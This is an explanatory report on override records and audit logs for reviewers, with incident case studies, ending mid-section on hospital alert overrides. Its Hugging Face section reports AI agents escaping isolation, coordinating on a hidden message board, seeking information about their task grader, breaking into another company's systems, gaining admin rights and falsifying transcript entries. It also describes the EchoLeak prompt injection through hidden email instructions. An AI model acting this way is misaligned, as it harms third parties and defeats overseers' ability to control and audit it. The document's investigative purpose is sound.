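# Recording human overrides of AI systems: reason codes, tamper-evident logs and what an independent reviewer needs

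## What an override record is and what a reviewer asks of it

An override record documents a person's decision to set aside an automated system's decision or recommendation. Hospitals, banks, warehouses and factories all use such systems, and most of them leave someone able to overrule the software. For example, a doctor may dismiss a drug warning, a clerk may change an order quantity, or an operator may stop a machine. Some laws now require this ability, including the European Union's AI Act for high-risk systems. Most overrides attract no attention afterwards, but when one goes wrong, an independent reviewer may have to work out what happened and why. The reviewer took no part in the event, does not answer to those who did, and has only records and interviews to work from.

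An override event is any human act that rejects, changes, stops or bypasses an automated system's output or safeguard. The definition is wide because a reviewer cannot know in advance which kind of act will matter.

### The payment case

The following case is constructed and describes no real bank.

At 14:02 UTC on 3 March 2026, a bank's fraud model, which rates payments for signs of fraud, scores a transfer of EUR 48,000 at 0.91 and holds it. At 14:06 a duty officer releases the transfer, choosing "verified with customer" from a list of reasons and adding a note that mentions the customer's hospital stay. The transfer turns out to be fraudulent, and five months later a reviewer comes to examine the case.

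### The forms of override

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives a detailed taxonomy of interventions. It separates systems that control something continuously, such as a self-parking car, from systems that decide case by case, such as fraud detection. It then ranks interventions by how much planning they demand of the user. The ranking is based on psychological theory, not observations of users. For record-keeping, it matters less than the record each kind of intervention leaves.

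Rejecting a recommendation can leave almost no record. In one of Herrmann's examples, a plant operator is warned that a pump is about to fail and deliberately lets it run to find out whether the prediction holds. In a log, a warning that someone considered and dismissed may look the same as one that nobody read. HL7, a standards body for health data, accepts this ambiguity in CDS Hooks, its specification for software that shows advice to clinicians on "cards". The clinician's software can report that the user accepted a suggestion or overrode the card. If the user ignores the card, the software reports nothing, partly because the user may still come back to it.

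Changing a recommendation leaves a fuller record if the system keeps both versions. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for work that people share with AI agents, represents an override as a structured comparison of the versions before and after the change, with a rationale. A flag shows whether the person kept the original intent, which helps a reviewer distinguish a reworded refund letter from a refused refund.

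People can also change a system's inputs instead of its output. Herrmann's plant operator might raise the pressure threshold for the pump, and the software's recalculated output would then match her judgment. A log that holds only the final output would show no disagreement. A sample record in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) keeps the scores from before and after the human's change. In this demonstration, software scores two explanations for an equipment fault, and a human steward removes one argument and adds another. The score for a faulty sensor falls from 0.907 to −1.016, the score for a faulty linkage stays at 0.839, and the linkage becomes the recorded cause.

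Stopping a running system is easy to confuse with taking over control. Suppose a driver halts a self-parking car while a group of preschoolers passes, then lets it carry on. That is a stop, because the car still does the parking. If the driver sees the car about to roll onto the soil around a tree and parks it by hand, the driver has taken over. The human produces the outcome during a takeover, so the record needs to show when control passed to the person and when it passed back.

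A safeguard can stay off after the reason for bypassing it has passed. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off the brake assistant because it brakes when cars merge closely in front of them, and who occasionally forget to switch it on again. An investigator who knows only when the driver switched the assistant off cannot tell whether it was working at the time of a later crash.

Herrmann uses "intervention" only for temporary acts, after which the system resumes. This excludes emergency stops, workarounds and permanent reconfiguration. Emergency stops and workarounds still belong in an override log, since a person who shuts the system down has overridden it just as much as one who pauses it. Reconfiguration is different because it changes every later case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, which halts, modifies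 or overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, which may redesign or retrain the system. A reviewer still has to know about a reconfiguration, but as part of finding out which system was running on the day.

A single act can take more than one of these forms. The duty officer in the payment case rejected the model's output and, because that output was a hold, also lifted a safeguard.

### Why approval is a different event

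By approving the payment, the duty officer overrode the fraud model's proposal to stop it. An approval lets a system's proposal take effect, while an override prevents it from taking effect or undoes it. A database that files both under "human decision" doesn't show whether the person accepted the system's proposal, which the reviewer badly needs to know.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) separates systems whose outputs humans can override from systems that require human judgement before certain actions run. If nobody acts, the first kind of system's decision stands, while the second kind's action is blocked. The absence of a log entry therefore means something different in each case. If a payment that required approval went through and the log shows no approval, either somebody bypassed the requirement or the log lost an entry, and both are alarming. If the log shows no override,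 the most likely explanation is that nobody objected.

Approval gates are common in AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists 15 production systems that pause the agent to ask a human, most of them before every command or outside call. People who answer that many prompts may stop reading them. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with an imagined clinician who accepts 95% of her software's recommendations. When she accepts one for a heart-failure drug, her click looks like agreement but is almost no evidence of judgement.

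Overrides are more informative, but less so than one might hope. In the same illustration, a nurse practitioner turns down the same drug because he has never started a patient on it and does not trust himself to. The record looks like disagreement with the recommendation. Clinicians do not label their overrides with such reasons, as Singh and colleagues point out, so an analyst has to infer the cause from patterns across many cases, which a reviewer with a single case does not have.

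An approval record supports only narrow conclusions. In an example from *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026), approval event ae-0042, a signed record and a sequence reference give evidence that a recorded approval existed and protect it against later denial or alteration. They give no evidence of what the approver understood. Shahid and colleagues likewise say that their protocol cannot defend against a human who approves without reading.

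One decision can contain both kinds of event, so it makes sense to number each event separately. In the equipment example, the steward rejects an argument, adds another, and then authorises the final label. Each step has its own sequence number, actor and reason.

### The vocabulary of the record

A **reason code** is an entry, such as "Verified with customer", that someone chooses from a fixed list to explain an override. The officer's note is free text, which is harder to count but can record details the list leaves out, including private facts such as a hospital stay.

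An **event identifier** is a unique label that other records can use to refer to one recorded event. It has to label the act itself. In the CDS Hooks specification, the feedback message carries the card's identifier, but HL7 warns that a service may receive feedback on the same card several times, so only the timestamp distinguishes one act from the next. A **correlation identifier** links records of the same action in different systems, such as a fraud model and a payment system. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes one evidence record per decision, with identifiers that link the record to the original request and to the tools that carried out the decision.

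An **audit trail** is the ordered set of records from which someone can reconstruct a sequence of actions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies in its glossary that the record must be sufficient to reconstruct events from inception to results. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, adds that the trail should be "independently verifiable". Independent verification is important here because the reviewer works outside the duty officer's department and should not have to rely on its account.

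The **writer** is the system or person that creates a record. A payment like the one above could easily have three writers: the model's software writes the score, the bank's case system writes the release, and the officer writes the note. Each can record only the information it receives, and a dishonest writer can enter false information from the start.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. If someone alters the stored score from 0.91 to 0.61, the program computes a different hash, and anyone who kept the old one can tell that the data changed, though the old hash does not reveal the original data. A **tamper-evident** log lets a checker detect later changes but does not prevent them.

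**Integrity** means that the entries have not changed since they were written. **Completeness** means that the log contains every event that belongs in it. A log can have integrity without completeness if every entry is intact but an important event was never recorded. Neither property shows that the entries are true. If the duty officer wrote "verified with customer" without speaking to the customer, the entry is false even if the log has preserved it perfectly.

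### The reviewer's questions

Shahid and colleagues include a list of questions that an auditor should be able to answer. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay by Kostakis Bouzoukas, has another, and *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lists what the record of a human decision should include. A fourth comes from Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum about a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. The lists overlap enough to merge:

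1. What did the system propose, and which version of it was running?
2. What did the person see at that moment?
3. What did the person do, and when?
4. With what authority did they do it?
5. What reason did they state?
6. What followed?
7. Is the record unchanged and complete?

The third question is usually the easiest to answer from ordinary logs. Phiri claims that many organisations can show that an override took place but far fewer can show its context. She gives no figures, so this is a practitioner's impression. Royce Priem, replying on the same page, explains why the second question is hard. What the clinician saw, and whether intervention was still possible, were states of a running system, so no one can recover them later unless they were recorded at the time.

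Authority is harder to establish than it looks, and *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) explains why. It defines a record E as answering a yes-or-no question D about particular events only if some procedure f exists such that f(E) gives the true answer to D in every case within scope. If two situations within scope have different true answers but would leave identical records, a reviewer cannot reliably answer D from the record alone.

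Suppose there are two versions of the afternoon of 3 March. In one, the duty officer has valid authority to release a transfer of this size. In the other, the bank withdrew that authority in the morning, but the software has not registered the change. A log that gives only the action, the time and the word "permitted" would be identical in both. Janssen argues that the record also needs typing, which maps each event to the category that the question uses, such as "act by an authorised releaser", and the relation on which the answer depends. Here, that relation is that someone had granted the authority, that it covered this act, and that nobody had revoked it by 14:06. He makes the same argument about whether a human could have intervened, because a log of what ran does not show whether anyone had both the power and the time to stop it.

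Janssen's argument is persuasive for logs as bare as the ones he assumes. Real logs may or may not be that bare, and he concedes that his criterion may be trivial if deployed records already contain the missing information. He has designed a test in which expert panels would answer the same questions from different kinds of record, but reports no results yet. He also claims only that typing and relation are necessary, and a record that has both can still be incomplete or false.

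### A log for debugging and a log for evidence

Programmers write debugging logs for their own use. They record whatever helps them find a fault, rename fields when the code changes, and delete old files to save space. These practices are proper, but they make the logs poor evidence. In the payment case, the reviewer arrives five months later. The log may no longer exist by then, and if it does, the people whose work is under review may have been free to edit it.

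*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* distinguishes logs from audit records by the obligations attached to them. A log is whatever the software emits, while an audit record has rules about how long the organisation keeps it, who may see it, how to protect it from change and who is responsible for it. NIST's *audit log* entry blurs this distinction by defining the term both as a chronological record of system activities and as a record that provides "documentary evidence of specific events", although a file can meet the first definition without meeting the second.

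An organisation also cannot always turn one into the other after the fact. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* argues that a trail assembled later from logs is inadequate, because an explanation should record the reasoning as it occurred. This is right about reasons and about what was on the screen, but it goes too far if it applies to the order of events, which someone can rebuild at any time from good timestamps and identifiers.

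Bouzoukas proposes a simple way to find out which kind of log an organisation has. In a "proof drill", a team picks one recent case and tries to assemble its file within a set time; he suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some workflows. The file should show what came in, what the system produced, what people did about it and which version was running, in a form an outsider can follow. He gives the hypothetical example of a firm whose software gave a customer's complaint low priority. When asked why, the firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no timestamped record linking the complaint to the software's output, any human review and the final routing.

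## Incident investigations: what the records could and could not show

Unlike a team running a proof drill, outsiders investigating a fatal accident or a large loss cannot choose their case, and they end up reading records that the organisation kept for other purposes. Four investigations show how much a reviewer can learn from such records. They concern AI agents that broke into another company's systems, a test car that killed a pedestrian, an accounting system whose figures supported false accusations against its users, and a share order thousands of times too large.

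### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents got round their limits by themselves, so the central acts were not human overrides. The case is still relevant because three outsiders tried to reconstruct it from the company's records and described in unusual detail where those records fell short. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined them under contract.

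In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report spending six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

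The team established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most seem to have wanted information about the program that would score their tasks. An AI classifier found this interest in 97 of the 100 agents it examined, though the team had no time to check the classifier's results closely. The records held the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and a log of actions alone would hardly have supported a finding about motive.

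The team's two main sources were a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries the agents had written themselves, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI held both. The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to ask the company for anything more.

### Who chose the transcripts

OpenAI selected the first records. On the first visit, the team received about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. It asked for more and got some 200 further transcripts and the full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI said it had found these transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. That is a sensible way to find the agents mainly responsible quickly, but it can miss agents that helped in less obvious ways, and the transcripts did not show how many it had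 missed.

The team used the message board to estimate how complete the transcripts were. Each message had been written by an agent, so the team drew 100 at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then searched for about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some matches the search missed, the transcripts held perhaps 30% of the relevant activity. The first two versions of the team's report therefore rested on a minority of the evidence, and the team told OpenAI so at the time.

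For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and searched for agents that had touched the main message board during the incident. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set. The team drew another 100 messages and this time traced 93 to the exact action, six only to an agent, and one to neither.

Wijk and colleagues conclude from this that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. That is slightly generous, since 99 successes in a random sample of 100 are compatible with a true share of about 95%. The transcripts were also incomplete. Some ended early, and others lost stretches of activity when an agent's working environment reset, so the team estimates that it could read a little over 90% of the board activity. A separate estimate, based on the resets alone, suggests that they erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

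The method is useful well beyond this case. Reviewers cannot find missing entries by reading the log alone, but they can find them by checking the log against a sample from a different record of the same events. For example, a reviewer at a bank could draw 100 released payments from the payment system and look for an override entry for each. This test can only find missing entries for events that the second record includes. In this case, the agents also communicated outside the main board, and the team relied largely on OpenAI's estimate that the board carried at least 95% of the traffic that passed through the same software.

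Completeness also affected the findings. Some transcripts, roughly 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified, which the team discovered only on its third visit.

### Dating actions that had no timestamps

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for single actions. OpenAI said that it could not recover those within the time and computing power available. The team therefore rebuilt them. It looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and used these as fixed points. Between two fixed points it spread the steps evenly. If one fixed point falls at time *a*, the next falls at time *b*, and *n* steps separate them, step *k* gets the time

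*a* + (*k*/*n*)(*b* − *a*).

Suppose an agent learns that it is 10:00 and, five steps later, that it is 10:10. The method dates the first of those steps to 10:02. If that step actually took eight minutes, the true time is 10:08, and the estimate is six minutes too early.

The team measured the error by hiding known times one by one and predicting each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the predictions fell within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster and the test works only where they do. The team also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten fixed points were right to within seconds, and the ten estimates were right to within a few minutes. Ten actions are a small sample for checking estimates spread across 1,300 transcripts, and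 the team expects errors of hours near the beginnings and ends of some of them.

Such errors do limited harm in a history that covers several days, though one event appeared to happen before the message board existed. The team could not say whether the transcript was out of order, the time was wrong, or the classifier had mislabelled the event. Timing errors matter more in override records. In the payment case, the fraud model's hold and the officer's release are four minutes apart, so an error of a few minutes in each could reverse their order. OpenAI's ability to supply 20 exact times suggests that the information existed somewhere. Recording a timestamp with each action takes almost no effort, whereas recovering thousands of them afterwards was evidently too much work.

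### Human stops that left gaps

Some of the widest gaps in the evidence for this incident resulted from human intervention. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage in the internal software store through which they were communicating. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and paused several evaluations. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which it said erased every message on the board that agents were using at the time. The team saw one transcript from before that date and no board activity between 26 June and 6 July. It had only OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

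After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had powered about 95% of the agents involved. The team could not run it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. This ruled out any attempt to reproduce the model's behaviour, and the wipe destroyed evidence that a copy would have saved, though both measures make sense as containment.

Wijk and colleagues write that they also do not know why a large share of two batches of agents stopped together early on 12 July, even though OpenAI had started the batches at different times. A person may have stopped them, they may have reached a spending limit, or something may have crashed. The transcripts would end the same way in each case. A record of each stop, naming who or what ordered it, would have shown which of these happened.

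The stop at the end of the attack is much better documented. Hugging Face reported that it cut the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show them losing access at that point. Two companies kept these records separately, and their accounts of this human action match. Hugging Face's records also provide an outside measure of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

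No outside party held a record against which the message board could be checked. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and by its own account agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it by 19 July. The team found that agents had tried to edit or delete messages. It found no successful attempt and thinks a material change is unlikely, but it cannot rule one out. If an outsider had held a hash of the board from 13 July, comparing it with the copy could have shown whether anything written before then had changed.

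### Reading and publishing the evidence

Once the team had nearly everything, it had far more than three people could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The team delegated most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, and checked their work by hand where it could. These analysis agents overlooked a large block of data in an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and one analysis agent summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

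The team examined the agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of them in the incident. The team noticed no deliberate deception but doubts it would have caught any. It says it could not have done the work in the time it had without AI help, which is surely right. But this means a reviewer can have the complete record and still depend on the organisation under review for the tools to read it.

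OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team noticed no sign of redaction. But the team could not confirm this, because it had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and so no originals to compare the transcripts with.

OpenAI also reviewed the report before publication and had the right to remove any non-public information. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some counts and details of method to protect intellectual property. In return, the team could describe the terms of its engagement and publish a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. This statement is useful because it gives readers some information about text they cannot see.

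The team knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and it says this affected judgement calls in the drafting, although it stands by its conclusions. A reviewer who needs an invitation does not formally answer to the company, but is less free than one who can demand the records.

### What investigators ask for

METR published a proposal for such investigations the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead or at least thoroughly review inquiries into the most serious incidents. They should establish what happened and trace the behaviour to its origins in training, which METR says could take weeks or months. METR asks for much more access than the team got.

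| METR asks for | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | Nearly complete transcripts, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
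| For deeper inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

A reviewer of a human override needs less of this, since the question is usually what a person did with an output rather than how training shaped the system. The first item still matters, because if a bank has replaced its fraud model since March, nobody can rerun the old one on the disputed payment unless the bank kept it.

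Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from possible causes and ask which records would confirm or exclude each one. They sort causes into three groups:

- **System factors** lie in how developers built the agent. They include training data, standing instructions and faults in the harness, the software that runs the agent and calls its tools.
- **Contextual factors** lie in the particular use, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden malicious instructions.
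- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose sensibly or carry out the choice. The term describes behaviour and implies no human-like mind.

One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information shows that the assistant's filters failed to stop this, but not whether the assistant mistook the hidden instructions for its user's or recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway. These two failures need different fixes. To tell which occurred, an investigator would need the email as the assistant received it, the intermediate prompts, the assistant's reasoning and a history of changes to its defences.

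Ezell and colleagues group the necessary records into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. In the activity logs, the agent's reasoning, its actions and metadata such as timestamps and identifiers are relevant to all three groups of causes. The Hugging Face investigation supports the emphasis on metadata, because the team had the reasoning and the actions but still spent part of its six days working out when things had happened. The reasoning needs more caution because, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its output.

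They also say an incident report should give the exact model and system version, basic facts about the tools, and redacted logs, while the company keeps complete logs to share with investigators on request. This works only if the logs still exist. They cite Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its rules. Some business customers could arrange for no storage. Ezell and colleagues propose longer periods for riskier uses, including help with financial decisions. Under a 30-day default, the reviewer in the payment case would find nothing unless someone had already raised an alarm.

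Their list has no separate entry for what a person approved, changed or stopped, which is a notable omission for override records. The prompts would include any instruction the user typed, but a click on a "stop" button might appear only in the harness's log, or nowhere. An investigator could then know exactly what an agent did but not whether a person had tried to prevent it.

### The Tempe crash

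Vehicle data can show far more precisely when a human took over. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

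*Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, and *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article, give the following sequence in their accounts of the findings.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects the pedestrian |
| 1.5 seconds | The system plans to swerve round her, treating her as a stationary obstacle |
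| 1.2 seconds | The car is travelling at 40 miles per hour and beginning to slow gradually |
| About 0.2 seconds | The system alerts the operator, who then grabs the wheel and so disengages it |

In between, the system repeatedly changed its classification of what it had detected. Each change reset its tracking, so it never determined that she was moving into the car's path.

The times show that the takeover in the last entry came too late to make a difference. Without them, the entry would look like a successful intervention, in which a human saw the danger and took control before the crash. If the log had recorded only whole seconds, the alert, the takeover and the impact could have had the same timestamp, and a reviewer could not have told whether the operator acted before the collision or because of it.

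A camera inside the car recorded where the operator was looking, which the driving system's data could not show. According to the NTSB, as quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. A reviewer needs both records because they support different criticisms. Judging by the system's data alone, she might have been an attentive driver who got a fifth of a second's warning. The video shows that she was inattentive, but it doesn't show the system's own failure over more than five seconds. Neither record shows what she would have done if the system had alerted her earlier.

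According to *Blind Spot*, Uber's developers had disabled their system's emergency steering and braking long before that evening because it behaved erratically. Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance, which includes automatic emergency braking, was also off whenever the computer was driving. A record of single overrides leaves out such reconfigurations, so a reviewer who studied only the operator's last-second grab at the wheel would not learn that the car had no working automatic emergency braking.

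Summaries of the crash also disagree about how the system classified the woman, and only the original data can settle the question. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system's labels for her alternated between "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "other", but the NTSB text quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News says that the system never accurately classified her as a pedestrian. The difference matters a great deal to a reviewer who must decide whether the system was programmed to respond to such a case.

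### Post Office Horizon

In Tempe it was clear who had taken the wheel, but in the Post Office Horizon case the parties disputed who had made an entry. Horizon is the accounting system of British post office branches. The subpostmasters who ran the branches entered transactions at the counter, and the supplier, Fujitsu, maintained the system behind it. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the branch's subpostmaster responsible, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters.

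Alan Bates and other subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and Mr Justice Fraser ruled on the technical questions in the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). He found that bugs in Horizon could cause discrepancies in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu's staff had been able to insert and alter branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, some inserted entries could look as if they came from the branch.

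A subpostmaster's wrong entry and an identical one made by a Fujitsu engineer could leave the same record under the branch's name, which is the problem Janssen's criterion describes. To tell them apart, the reviewer would need another record, such as a log of Fujitsu's access that its engineers could not edit.

A tamper-evident log alone would not have solved the problem, because an inserted entry can carry a misleading name from the start. A system can prevent this only if it takes the writer's identity from the login instead of letting the writer choose it.

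The subpostmasters bore the consequences but had the least access to the evidence. They saw their own branch's accounts, while the supplier held the records of remote access and known faults. To show that the supplier had intervened, they had to get proof from the supplier itself or from the Post Office, which was accusing them.

The judgment deals with what the system made possible but does not establish what caused each shortfall, and for many old cases the surviving records may never allow that. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, has examined the scandal at much greater length, but the first volume of its final report covers the human impact and compensation, not the technical questions. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* said the rest would appear in September 2026 at the earliest, and that even this was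 unlikely. It also said the police were waiting for the full report before recommending any charges.

### Citigroup's share order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London office meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but made an error while entering it and created one worth $444 billion. *All fingers and thumbs*, a note on the case by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, adds that it was a UK bank holiday and that the trader worked on the Delta 1 desk, using an order system called PTE.

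According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Citigroup's controls then blocked $255 billion. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm that was to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the incident ended. That was less than 1% of what had reached it, but about 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

Between the error and the sale, the trader dismissed a pop-up alert. LBC's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in 'fat-finger' error* reports that the trader could do so without scrolling down to read all the warnings. A log entry reading "warning displayed, user confirmed" would be accurate, but it would suggest an informed decision that may never have happened. To find out what the trader could have known, a reviewer needs the text that was visible before any scrolling and the time between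 the alert and the click. Even these records would not prove that the trader read the visible text.

The order record also doesn't show what the trader intended, since a mistaken order and a deliberate one can leave the same entry. It can show that the trader entered $444 billion, but the intended $58 million has to come from another source, such as the trader's explanation or the papers behind the order.

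The regulators directed their criticism at the firm. The FCA fined it £27.8 million for failures of skill, care and diligence and of management and control (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, fined it a further £33.9 million, partly because it had breached the rules on controls for algorithmic trading (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). LBC reports that the FCA criticised "poor design" and "ineffective" real-time monitoring. An override log that named the trader and the time, but kept no copy of the alert, would have led a reviewer to focus on the trader rather than the screen that made the mistake so easy.

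Citigroup settled with the FCA and received a 30% discount on the fine. Because it settled, no tribunal tested the account in the notice against the underlying logs, and the public has to trust the regulator's description of them.

### Why cases cannot give a rate

Each of these investigations is good evidence that a particular gap can mislead a reviewer, since one well-documented case is enough to show that this can happen. Horizon proves that an entry under one person's name can be another person's work, and would prove it even if this had happened in only one branch.

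These four cases cannot show how often override records are poor, because they came to light only after someone died, lost a great deal of money, went to court or attacked another company. An officer who releases a payment for a bad reason and happens to be right leaves the same poor record, but no regulator asks to see it. The investigators also had unusual powers or unusual invitations to investigate, so the cases are weak evidence of what an ordinary reviewer would find.

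Collecting more incidents would still not show how often override records fail. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major AI developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, but nobody has published how many agent runs those cases came from. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents depend on news reports and voluntary submissions, which rarely include logs. An estimate of the failure rate for override records would have to start from all the overrides in some workplace, including the thousands that nobody had any reason to investigate.

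## Override reasons recorded in hospitals and other workplaces

Hospital prescribing software allows something close to such a count, because it logs the warnings that prescribers override and often prompts them for a reason. It has produced the largest collection of recorded override reasons found so far.

In most hospitals, a prescriber, usually a doctor, orders a drug on screen, and the software compares the order with the patient's record. If it finds a possible problem, such as an allergy or another drug that interacts with the new one, it shows an alert. The prescriber can then cancel the order, change it, or override the alert and give a reason. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules that experts have approved in advance, not from machine learning.

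An override log is less useful to a reviewer when the reasons in it are missing, uninformative or false. A researcher can usually detect the first two problems from the log alone, by counting the blanks and reading the text. Detecting a false reason takes a second record, such as the patient's chart, because a false reason looks the same as a true one in the log.

### Missing reasons

Three studies show how often prescribers override alerts without giving a reason. The oldest, *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007), covers 291,890 overrides at six US Veterans Affairs medical centres in 2003 and 2004. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) covers 496 overrides from 2009 to 2011 at primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The largest, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision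 support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022), covers two Saudi hospitals between June 2015 and December 2017, where physicians overrode 4.2 million alerts, or 95% of the total.

| Setting | How prescribers had to answer | Overrides with no reason |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs centres, 2003–2004 | Type a reason for each critical alert | 53% of critical alerts |
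| Harvard-linked practices, 2009–2011 | Choose from five entries, and explain "other" | 16% ("other" with no explanation) |
| Saudi hospitals, 2015–2017 | Choose from a menu | 37.7% |

All three systems supposedly required a reason. The Veterans Affairs researchers suspect that their software accepted a press of the space bar or the Enter key as an answer. In the Saudi hospitals, "no overridden reason selected" was an option on the menu, so physicians could meet the requirement without giving a reason. A reviewer who reads in a bank's procedures that a reason is mandatory therefore knows little about what the log will contain. These counts only describe what prescribers did with the prompts they had, so trials would be needed to find out whether a different prompt would draw more answers.

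Counting blank entries can also understate the problem. If a prescriber at a Veterans Affairs centre triggered several alerts in one session, and at least one was critical, the software asked for a single comment and attached it to all of them. A reason written for one alert could appear beside another that the prescriber had never considered. The researchers suggest this as one explanation for why 4% of the less serious alerts had a reason, although the software did not normally ask for one.

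Prescribers probably leave many overrides unexplained because they receive so many alerts. Alsaidan and colleagues counted 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Across both hospitals, almost 80% of alerts warned of a duplicate drug. A physician prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, might have to combine tablets of different strengths, which could trigger several duplicate warnings that need little explanation to override. The Veterans Affairs researchers add that prescribers may see an alert as an aid meant only for them, or assume that colleagues can find the explanation in the patient's record.

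Slight and colleagues checked the charts for the 80 overrides in which the prescriber had chosen "other" and typed nothing, and found a possible reason in 70 of them. A missing reason is therefore poor evidence of a bad decision. But the chart shows only a reason the prescriber could have had, and a reviewer who finds it years later does not know whether the prescriber was thinking of it at the time.

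### Reasons that explain nothing

The reason chosen most often in the Saudi hospitals, for just over 43% of overrides, was "physician approved override". This only repeats what the log already showed, that the physician overrode the alert. The next most common reasons, "physician reviewed drug interaction" (7.8%) and "physician clinical judgement" (5.5%), are hardly more informative.

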